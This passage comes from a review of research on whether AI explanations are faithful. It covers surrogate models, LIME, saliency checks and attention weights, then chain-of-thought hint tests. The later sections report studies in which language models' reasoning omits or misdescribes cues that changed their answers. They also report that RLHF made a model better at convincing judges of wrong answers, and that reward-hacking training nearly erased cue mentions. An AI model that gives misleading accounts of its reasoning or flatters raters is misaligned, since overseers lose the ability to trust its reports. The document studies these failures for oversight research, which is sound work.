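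Their paper ruled out bad tests of faithfulness but did not supply a direct way to measure it. After it appeared, researchers proposing a new method had to show more than that readers liked its explanations.

### Training on human approval

The builders of expert systems chose the wording of explanations themselves, but developers of language models often use people's approval to shape it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first so that the second scores its answers higher. Critics argue that this training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

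The argument's first premise is that training makes a model produce more of whatever its raters prefer. Developers use such training for this purpose because it works, though imperfectly.

Its second premise is that raters reward how an account reads. They see the answer's text but not the computation behind it, so they can reward an explanation for being clear, sensible or consistent with facts they know. They have no direct way to reward it for describing the model's process correctly. This premise is hard to dispute for ordinary rating, because even raters who knew more about the subject would still see only the text.

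The third premise is that a less accurate text sometimes reads better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

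In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but RLHF made it better at convincing these judges without making it better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and about 18 on programming problems.

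That is good evidence that approval can reward convincing errors, but only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because neither team tested whether a model's account described how it had reached its answer. Approval could reward misleading explanations even more than wrong answers, since a rater with enough time can find a wrong answer but can't look at the process behind it. The effect could also be weaker for explanations if the faithful account is the one that reads best, because approval would then favour it.

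Faithful explanations probably read worse in some cases. If a model agrees with a user's diagnosis mainly because the user sounded sure of it, the faithful explanation is "I agreed because you seemed confident." A rater would probably prefer a paragraph about symptoms. The argument is therefore strongest where a model's real reasons are poor, which is also where a reader most needs to know them.

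### Readers who learn to check

One reply is that the argument treats readers as passive. People can learn that fluent text is easy to produce and check it before they believe it. If raters do this, training will reward explanations that hold up when checked. Even Langer's experiment gives this some support, since the empty reason stopped working when the favour was larger.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) give better evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they followed its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. The researchers concluded that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. An explanation can reduce mistaken reliance if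 it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out, as a line drawn through a difficult maze does.

Developers can also train models to write text that is easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. People with limited time then became better at judging its solutions. When the researchers trained the model to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, people became worse at judging them. Checking therefore helps most when the model was trained to be checkable, and a reader usually can't tell from the text what the training rewarded.

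Darlington reports that expert physicians are more likely than beginners to use explanations to resolve disagreements, verify advice and explore other diagnoses, while beginners use them more for learning. Beginners, whom a poor explanation is most likely to mislead, are therefore also less likely to check it.

The reply is strongest for answers and facts. A reader can check whether a line through a maze reaches the exit without knowing how the program found it. But careful reading alone cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. The applicant whose lender printed "Your income is too low" could compare her income with the lender's published limit. To find out whether the program had used her income, somebody would have to run her application again with a higher figure and see whether the decision changed.

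## Simple models that stand in for complex ones

MYCIN and XPLAIN could explain themselves because people had written down the rules or principles behind them. A trained neural network has only its weights. An early survey, Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes networks as black boxes and reports that researchers were trying to extract something like an expert system's rules from them. Researchers had to construct explanations from outside the network, either by fitting a simpler second model to its behaviour or by scoring how much each part of the input influenced the output.

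A second model, unlike a translation of a program's own rules, may not match the network, so researchers have to compare the two. From the 1990s they usually reported the match as a percentage.

### Rules from a trained network

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces this work to the late 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems that used a neural network as the knowledge base. To explain the systems' conclusions, he wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network.

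Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed such methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. According to Zhou's summary, they classified the methods by how much each one uses the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and learn rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. Eclectic methods do some of both.

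One method of the time, which Thrun used in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, was validity interval analysis. It tracks ranges of values through a network and can verify that a proposed rule is consistent with that network. But the method had no way of searching for a short set of rules, and some other methods produced far more rules than anyone could read. Zhou adds that extracting rules is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for all large networks.

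### TREPAN and the agreement rate

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, a pedagogical method that produced short explanations. TREPAN builds a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer. It can generate an input, run the network on it and use the result to build the tree.

To build a decision tree that imitates a neural network, TREPAN first labels the training examples with the network's answers instead of the correct ones. At each branch, it looks for the question that best separates those answers. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree because each question divides the remaining ones. TREPAN generates more, so it always has at least 1,000 for choosing a question. Its questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which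 keeps the tree small.

TREPAN decides which branch to extend next by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 30% of inputs, with disagreement on 20% of them, scores 0.06. TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 10% of inputs, with disagreement on half of them, which scores 0.05. In the experiments, the tree stopped growing at 15 questions.

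Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree gives the same classification as the network. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
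| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and were often much smaller. On the protein-coding DNA task, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

The agreement rates are harder to interpret because any two models that have learned the same task well will mostly agree, however differently they work. The voting task has only two possible answers, the two parties. C4.5 was wrong on 10.8% of examples and the network on 7.8%, so they could have disagreed on at most 18.6%. C4.5's trees were built without using the network, yet they agreed with it at least 81.4% of the time. TREPAN's 95.9% is a real improvement on 81.4%, but less impressive than it would be without such a high baseline.

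On the promoter task, TREPAN's trees matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network. Zhou explains why this can happen. He defines the two measures as

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f<sub>R</sub>(x) ≠ f<sub>N</sub>(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f<sub>R</sub>(x) ≠ h(x)]

where f<sub>R</sub> is the answer from the rules, f<sub>N</sub> is the network's answer and h is the correct one. When the network makes a mistake, the rules can copy it and lose accuracy, or avoid it and lose fidelity. Zhou thought researchers were confusing two goals. People who want an accurate model they can read should ignore fidelity. People who want to understand a particular network need fidelity, and should not be pleased when the rules do better than the network.

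Zhou assumed that rules which copy a network's behaviour closely enough will reveal how it works. But the agreement rate measures only how often the rules and the network give the same answer, so it is a weaker standard than the fidelity that Moore and Paris required.

### An agreement rate of 95%

Suppose the lender in the earlier example replaces its rules with a network trained on its past decisions. The network has in effect learned list B, the postcodes that flood. It refuses every application for a house in one of those postcodes and approves all the others. An analyst wants a simple rule to show customers. There are thousands of postcodes, so she leaves them out and fits a surrogate to the network's decisions using a few readable facts, such as income, debts and the age of the house.

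The districts by the river happen to be the oldest part of town. The analyst tests her surrogate on 100 applications.

| | Built before 1950 | Built later |
|---|---|---|
| On list B (network refuses) | 38 | 2 |
| Not on list B (network approves) | 3 | 57 |

The surrogate refuses a loan for any house built before 1950. It matches the network's decision in 95 of 100 cases, 38 of them refusals and 57 approvals. The analyst reports a fidelity of 95%, and the lender tells applicants that their houses are too old, even though the network does not use the age of the house.

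An applicant who believes this explanation may find a newer house on the same street, and the network will reject her application again. Only five applications in the test could have shown which feature the network uses, because in the rest postcode and age would lead to the same decision. The surrogate gets all five wrong. If the test had included no such applications, the surrogate would have scored 100% and still relied on the wrong feature.

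The analyst could have found the mistake by taking one refused application and changing only the date of the house. TREPAN does something similar while building a tree, since it generates inputs by picking each feature's value at random. If it were given the postcodes, it would probably find the right rule. But Craven and Shavlik calculated fidelity on ordinary test examples, so a tree that used the wrong feature could still have scored well.

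### LIME explains one prediction at a time

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. The simple model has to match the complex one only near that case, not everywhere, a requirement they called local fidelity.

In one of their examples, a classifier sorts messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain why it labelled a particular message "atheism", LIME goes through these steps:

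1. It represents the message as a list of words, each present or absent, regardless of what features the classifier uses. For a photograph it would use patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
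5. It fits a linear model, which adds up a score for each word, using no more than a fixed number of words. Those words and their scores are the explanation.

The general form of the objective is

ξ(x) = argmin<sub>g ∈ G</sub> [ L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, x is the case to explain, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME looks for the g with the smallest total. In the linear version,

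L = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent words. The weight is π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An identical copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has about 0.37, and one at twice that distance has about 0.02.

The classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME revealed a flaw that this figure did not show. The classifier depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

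Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME in a way that would have caught the loan surrogate. They trained classifiers simple enough to inspect, which used at most ten features for any decision, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is stronger evidence than an agreement rate, but researchers can collect it only when they already know which features the model used, and they don't know this for the networks that most need explaining.

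In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Unlike many explanations in experiments on reliance, these made people more sceptical of a bad model. However, the fault was easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow.

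"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges two limits of its method. If a model labels brown-tinted photographs "retro", no set of image patches can explain the answer, because the tint is everywhere. A linear model can also fail when the complex model is far from linear even near the case being explained.

An invented classifier gives the review "not good" a 10% chance of being positive. It gives "good" alone 90%, "not" alone 30%, and an empty review 50%. If LIME weighted these four versions equally, its best linear fit would score "not" at −0.5 and "good" at +0.1. A reader would conclude that "good" had made the review look slightly more positive, even though deleting the word raises the chance from 10% to 30%. The fit misses all four values by 15 percentage points. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring such errors and showing them to users, which would at least warn them here.

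A message with half its words deleted may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real messages.

### Lipton's warning

Zachary Lipton described the general worry in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), when methods like LIME were still new. He distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. People's explanations of their own decisions are post-hoc in this sense, and he did not think such explanations were worthless.

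Lipton worried that developers who adjust explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands might, deliberately or not, end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this to college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He also gave the example of a game-playing model whose commentary came from a second model trained on human players' explanations, much like the text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg later described.

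Lipton did not measure any of this. He asked researchers to state the purpose of a post-hoc explanation and show that the explanation served it. People can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias, a danger that *SHLIME* (2025) links to Lipton's paper.

### Explaining a network with random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly affected a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers had often judged these maps by eye. If a network labeled an image "bird" and the map highlighted the bird, the map seemed right.

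In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the network's saliency maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps produced by gradients and by Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last image-processing layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network.

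Integrated gradients and a related method multiply a gradient by the input, so the shape of the picture stays visible in the resulting map. A person could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the positive and negative values were so scrambled that their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a partly random network for a real explanation.

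In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They gave the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations look the same as those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they cannot show how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

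A method that fails these tests is not describing what the network learned, but passing them proves much less. Even a program that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of dots would pass easily, because new weights would give new dots.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test also depend on the task. It used images containing more than one object and trained networks to label only one of them, so a good map should highlight only that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still work on others. The failure is still a problem for someone using the method on ordinary photographs, where an outline of the main object looks convincing whether or not the network used it.

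Reviewers still take the original results seriously. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the tested methods fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, concludes that the methods that failed cannot effectively help users understand a model, even though they do well on other measures. Developers also run the check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

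### The dispute over attention weights

Many language networks seemed to contain a ready-made explanation. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight, and the network combines its internal representations of the words in proportion to these weights. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map to show which words mattered. Unlike a surrogate, the weights are part of the computation, so the heat map looks rather like one of MYCIN's traces.

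Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading partly by comparing attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed without it. The rankings matched poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, attention and gradients, one of the other measures, scored 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey messages from baseball ones. In a much simpler network, which read each word separately, the score for film reviews was about 0.65.

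Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would give the same answer. In one negative film review, the network had put heavy weight on "waste". They moved the weight to other words, including "was", and the network's score stayed at 0.01. Heat maps of the two sets of weights would lead readers to attribute the same score to different words. This is probably because the network's representation of each word already includes information from the whole review, so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it.

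Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the network that computes the weights and chosen new ones separately for each text. They had not produced a network that would compute those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, even if it is not the only possible one.

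They then tested whether the networks needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. The score for classifying hockey and baseball messages hardly fell, from 0.942 to 0.934 (1 is perfect). When the weights affect the score so little, changing them cannot settle whether attention explains anything. Equal weights lowered the score more for predicting diabetes from hospital notes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

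They also trained complete networks to make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they supplied each set to a simpler model that read one word at a time. For film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones, which suggests that the original weights held some information about which words matter. But for anaemia, the new weights did just as well as the originals.

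The two teams were partly asking different questions. Jain and Wallace asked whether the highlighted words caused the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can carry useful information about words, which is a lower standard. Someone who reads a heat map as the reason for a particular answer needs the weights to meet the higher standard, so the swapped weights still give that reader grounds for caution.

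The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* predicted that the debate over whether attention explains a model's output would continue for some time. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tried to avoid this debate by choosing tasks where attention matched other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that attention still could not serve as an explanation. But they measured trust and reliance, which depend on more than whether an explanation is faithful.

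### Models that need no stand-in

Cynthia Rudin proposed avoiding surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A surrogate that agreed with the original model on every case would make the original unnecessary, so a surrogate used alongside the original must be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. For decisions in courts and hospitals, she recommended models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. The lender in the example would run the rule about list B and print it.

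Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data are meaningful facts in a table. Craven and Shavlik's results show that this claim doesn't always hold. On heart disease data, their network was 84.5% accurate, while the ordinary tree was 71.0% accurate. But the data covered only 303 patients, the tree-building program dated from 1993, and later methods for finding short rules are better. The claim has to be tested for each task, and it is less plausible for photographs or free text.

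Lipton had already raised other difficulties for this position. A long list of rules or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. Linear models often match a network's accuracy only after engineers have converted the inputs into unintuitive features. He also thought that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust might conflict with the larger aim of improving health care.

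Even a readable model can mislead. Lipton points out that a linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age and weak immunity. Vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those factors may associate the vaccine with illness. A reader could see the exact weight the model uses and still wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

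### What the field remembered

Rudin's advice resembles Swartout and Moore's earlier recommendation that expert systems draw their explanations from the knowledge they actually use. Researchers on neural networks did not always know or mention that work. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* cites a MYCIN paper and several works on explanation in advice-giving systems, but neither Craven and Shavlik nor Lipton cited any of the expert-system papers on explanation.

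Ramakrishnan and Shah (2016), in *Towards Interpretable Explanations for Transfer Learning in Sequential Tasks*, cited Swartout, Clancey, and Wick and Thompson. They repeated the case for separately built justifications but not the objection that such justifications may be unfaithful, though their paper was a short position statement with little room for history.

Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues traced explainable AI back to expert systems in *A Historical Perspective of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Clancey co-wrote *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) with Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman and others, a long review that covers expert systems and teaching programs as well as recent methods. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), looked further back, to philosophy and psychology, and complained that most researchers relied on their own intuitions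 about what makes an explanation good.

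## Testing language models' stated reasons by changing the question

Methods such as LIME explain a network from the outside. Researchers also trained networks to write their own reasons in ordinary sentences, and later language models could do this without special training. A reader cannot tell from the sentences alone whether they give the real reasons for an answer, so researchers change the question and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

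### Models trained to write reasons beside their answers

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added an explanation-writing component to a network that decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, if an adult is holding a stick in the first sentence and is empty-handed in the second, the right label is "contradiction". The team paid people to explain the correct labels for about 570,000 pairs, and trained the component to write similar ones.

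Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α · L<sub>label</sub> + (1 − α) · L<sub>explanation</sub>

The first error measures how far the network's label is from the correct one, and the second measures how far its explanation is from the wording a person wrote. Neither measures whether the explanation matches how the network chose the label.

This matters because such networks can take shortcuts. Earlier researchers had found that a network could label 67% of pairs correctly after reading only the second sentence, partly because words such as "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network could therefore label a pair a contradiction because of the word "sleeping", while the part that generates explanations produced a sensible comparison of the two scenes.

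Adding the explanation generator barely changed accuracy, which went from 84.01% to 83.96%. Camburu and colleagues then graded the explanations for 80 correctly labelled pairs, which scored about 35% on average. They also reversed the order, so that one network generated an explanation and a second predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, but the best version's explanations scored 64%. The label now depended on the explanation, but the results didn't show why the first network had generated that explanation.

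Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched the best version of the model for contradictory explanations. They trained another network to generate a sentence that might prompt a given explanation, then fed it the opposite of what the model had written. In one example, about a man snowboarding in midair, the model explained once that snowboarding is done outside and once that it is not. Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed.

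These contradictions do not prove that the explanations were unfaithful. The second network chose its labels from the explanations alone, so both statements about snowboarding did determine a label. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that detects a dog in a photograph when processing one question but misses it when processing another. Its two explanations would contradict each other, yet both would be faithful.

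### Reasoning written before the answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got language models to write out reasons by putting a few worked examples before a question, without collecting hundreds of thousands of explanations. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the worked answer gives the steps 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote similar steps for the new question. With eight such examples, Google's largest PaLM model beat the previous best result on a standard set of maths word problems.

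The reasoning steps helped only when they came before the answer. When the examples put them after the answer, the model did about as well as it did with no reasoning. This suggests that the written reasoning contributes to the answer on problems like these.

Wei and colleagues called the text "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour. They added that it suggested how the model might have reached an answer, and that fully describing the computation remained an open question. Many later readers dropped this qualification, perhaps because the reasoning usually looks right. The team checked 50 texts that led to correct answers and found all but two sound, but a model can also give a sound argument for a correct answer it reached some other way.

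Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long stretch of reasoning before giving a separate final answer.

### How the hint test works

Like Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment, a hint test adds a cue to a question, then checks whether the cue changed the answer and whether the model's text mentions it. The tester follows these steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a cue and record the answer.
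2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the cued option.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases mention the cue.

The result is a simple fraction:

rate = m / n

where n is the number of answers that moved to the cued option and m is the number of those whose text mentions the cue.

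Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions with four options each, then asks each question again with a cue toward an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the cued option on 200 questions, and its explanation mentions the cue in 90 of those. The rate of mentioning the cue is therefore 90/200, or 45%.

Some of those 200 answers would have changed anyway, because a model may answer the same question differently on another occasion. Suppose that 40 more answers move to an option that is neither the original choice nor the cued one. Each question has two such options, so each attracted about 20 answers for no reason connected with the cue. About 20 answers probably moved to the cued option by chance as well, which leaves 180 that the cue changed. If the 90 texts that mention the cue all belong to those 180, the corrected rate is 90/180, or 50%. With k options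 and u answers that moved elsewhere,

corrected rate = m / (n − u / (k − 2))

This correction assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over the options, which is doubtful if one wrong option is especially tempting. A tester can avoid the assumption by asking each question twice without a cue and counting how many answers change to the option the cue would suggest.

A low rate of mentioning the cue does not show that a model makes false claims about it, because the usual count treats omissions and false denials alike. Suppose the professor's opinion moves an answer from B to C. The model might argue for C from the chemistry without mentioning the professor, which omits a cause. It might also add "I would have chosen C anyway", which is false. The omission alone still misleads a reader who wants to know what would have changed the answer, but compared with a false denial, it is much weaker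 evidence that the model is hiding anything.

### Results from 2023 and 2025

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this way of testing chain of thought. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts included worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, and others suggested an answer. These cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the cues.

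Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. They added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from history to medicine, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Rewarding a model for correct answers raised the rate of mentions only modestly before it levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit cues for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

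Later papers quote these results inconsistently. Young gives 39% as DeepSeek-R1's overall rate in one paper, but in another gives it as the model's rate for sycophantic cues, such as an expert's opinion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for reasoning models at less than 20%. Rates differ so much between cues that a figure is hard to interpret unless the paper also names the cue.

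### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from the same two sources and his own versions of the six cues. One cue gave a professor's opinion, and another told the model that it had chosen the cued option in an earlier conversation. Three more presented the option as the answer in the question's metadata, in the automatic grader's key, or in an answer key obtained without permission. The sixth only moved the option to first place, and Young left it out of his main analysis.

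The five written cues changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the accompanying texts as acknowledging the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation; for example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but this does not show that the model had become more faithful. Young made his cues more explicit, and one even told the model to use the information. He also suggests that the judge may have applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the version of DeepSeek-R1 he used through an online service may have differed from the earlier one. His formula does not correct for chance, and a correction would probably have raised his rates a little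 further.

Models were least likely to acknowledge the claim about their own earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge the stolen answer key (79.4%). Young also reports a larger contrast found by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may mention a hint partly because the hint is strange. If so, tests with stolen answer keys will overstate how often models mention ordinary influences.

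### What counts as a mention

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three classifiers judge the same 10,276 texts. The first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement of the cue in 74.4% of the texts. The second began with the same search and passed the remaining texts to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, was instructed to decide whether the answer depended on the cue, and gave a rate of 69.7%.

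The gap was much wider for some cues than for others.

| Cue | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automatic grader's key | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Much of the disagreement between the phrase search and Claude Sonnet 4 came from texts like one that says the professor suggested B and then, after careful analysis of the chemistry, "I also arrive at B". The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. For the professor cue, the phrase search counted 883 texts that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 2 that the phrase search rejected. Cohen's kappa was only 0.06,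 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for judging faithfulness, because in these cases the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion. Unless the answer changed by chance, "I also arrive at B" misdescribes what happened. The looser reading suits someone who only wants to know whether the text contains enough to raise suspicion.

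The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the classifier. Young had no human judgements to check the classifiers against, so his study shows how much the results depend on the classifier, but not which classifier is most accurate.

### Thinking text and final answers

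Many users read only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, these words appeared only in the thinking text. They appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with such words in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 final answers.

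The title of that paper implies more than its method can establish. Young searched for single words, and some of them, such as "source", "pattern" and "previously", can easily appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the cue. Thinking texts often run to thousands of words, which makes accidental matches more likely. He also counted every answer that matched the cued wrong option, including answers the model might have given without the cue. A two-sentence final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so it may omit the cue simply because it is short. Even so, anyone who reads only the final answer will miss many of the cues that the thinking text mentions.

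### Preferences found in emails and notes

Another objection is that hint tests are artificial, since few people attach a stolen answer key to a chemistry question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built more realistic cues from emails, Slack messages, browsing history and personal notes. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the material reveals the user's politics.

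The researchers varied where the cue appeared and how directly it stated the user's preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool that the model had apparently called, such as a search of the user's emails. It was either a plain summary of the preference or the raw messages from which the model would have to infer it.

The researchers also counted a text only if the model stated in it that it was tailoring its answer to the user. A text that merely mentioned that the user is conservative and then argued for the conservative side did not count. If half of all answers follow the user's preference and 40% of those come with such a statement, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of all answers follow the preference without one.

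All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between tool and message by no more than 7 points.

These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. Each question had only two sides, and answers took the user's side in about half of the cases (43% to 58%, depending on the condition), so some of them probably did so by coincidence. Gema and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had not taken a side without the cue, but this filter does not show that the cue determined which side the model took. A second judge reproduced the main pattern but gave higher rates for every model.

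### Contradictory answers without a cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no cues. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers no to both must be wrong once, and its reasons for the two answers may be inconsistent.

In one example, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, and its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the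 second.

A single contradiction could be an accident, so the team set three conditions before counting a pair as unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points.
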